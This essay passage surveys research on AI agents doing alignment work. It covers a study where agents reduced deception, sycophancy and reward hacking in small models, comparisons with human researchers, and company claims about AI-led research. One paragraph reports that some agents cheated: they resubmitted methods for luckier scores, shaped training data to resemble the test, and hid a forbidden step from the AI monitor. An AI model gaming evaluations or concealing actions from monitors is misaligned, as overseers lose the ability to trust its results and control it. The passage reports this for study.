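Fast AI research could shorten the wait. Clymer estimates that systems working at ten times human speed could do about five years of human work in six months. Carlsmith agrees that automation would reduce the pressure on developers to hold back, but he still thinks it extremely important that they be able to slow down. Developers could also use the same speed to make AI more capable, so a six-month delay helps only if the systems spend enough of it on alignment.

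### Tests of AI as an alignment researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI systems can do some of this work. In this Anthropic study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program then scored the model.

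The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes. For example, a method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 closes half the gap. The researchers took the geometric mean across several tests, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another would score 60%. If a method brought no improvement on even one test, it would score zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

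The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. All ten also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's summary, though a chart in the paper gives 82% for the agents. But the agents tried more than 160 methods and learned from each result, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas. The comparison shows that an agent with many attempts can beat a person with one, which is still useful to know because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a person about $150.

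The study shows competence at reducing failures that researchers have already identified and can measure. Chen and colleagues chose such failures partly because a test, rather than a fallible human judge, decides whether a method works, so the study avoids the problem that most worries Bowkis and colleagues. The main experiments also used a very capable model to train much weaker ones, whereas a successor would usually be more capable than the system that aligned it.

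One smaller experiment was more like building a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the trained model came close to the released Opus 4.8 on the ten kinds of behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish overall alignment. In a separate study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and again outperformed human researchers. A chain of successors needs a similar skill, but here too the agents could run experiments and improve.

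Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to resemble the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. These are failures of motive in a system doing alignment research. The researchers excluded these runs, but the figure doesn't show how many others they missed. The monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

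Results on open-ended research are much weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors judged the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour answers that resemble their own. Still, the main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which did so well when it had a score to improve. It seems to have difficulty deciding what to try and what the results mean, and a system would also need these skills to judge whether its successor is safe.

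AI companies are already handing some of their AI research to their models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

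These figures measure how much AI contributes to research, not how good it is at alignment. They are consistent with AI's skill at alignment improving as fast as its skill at building AI, but also with it improving more slowly. A company could help settle this by reporting its alignment work separately, along with how often later tests overturned an AI system's conclusion that a model was safe.
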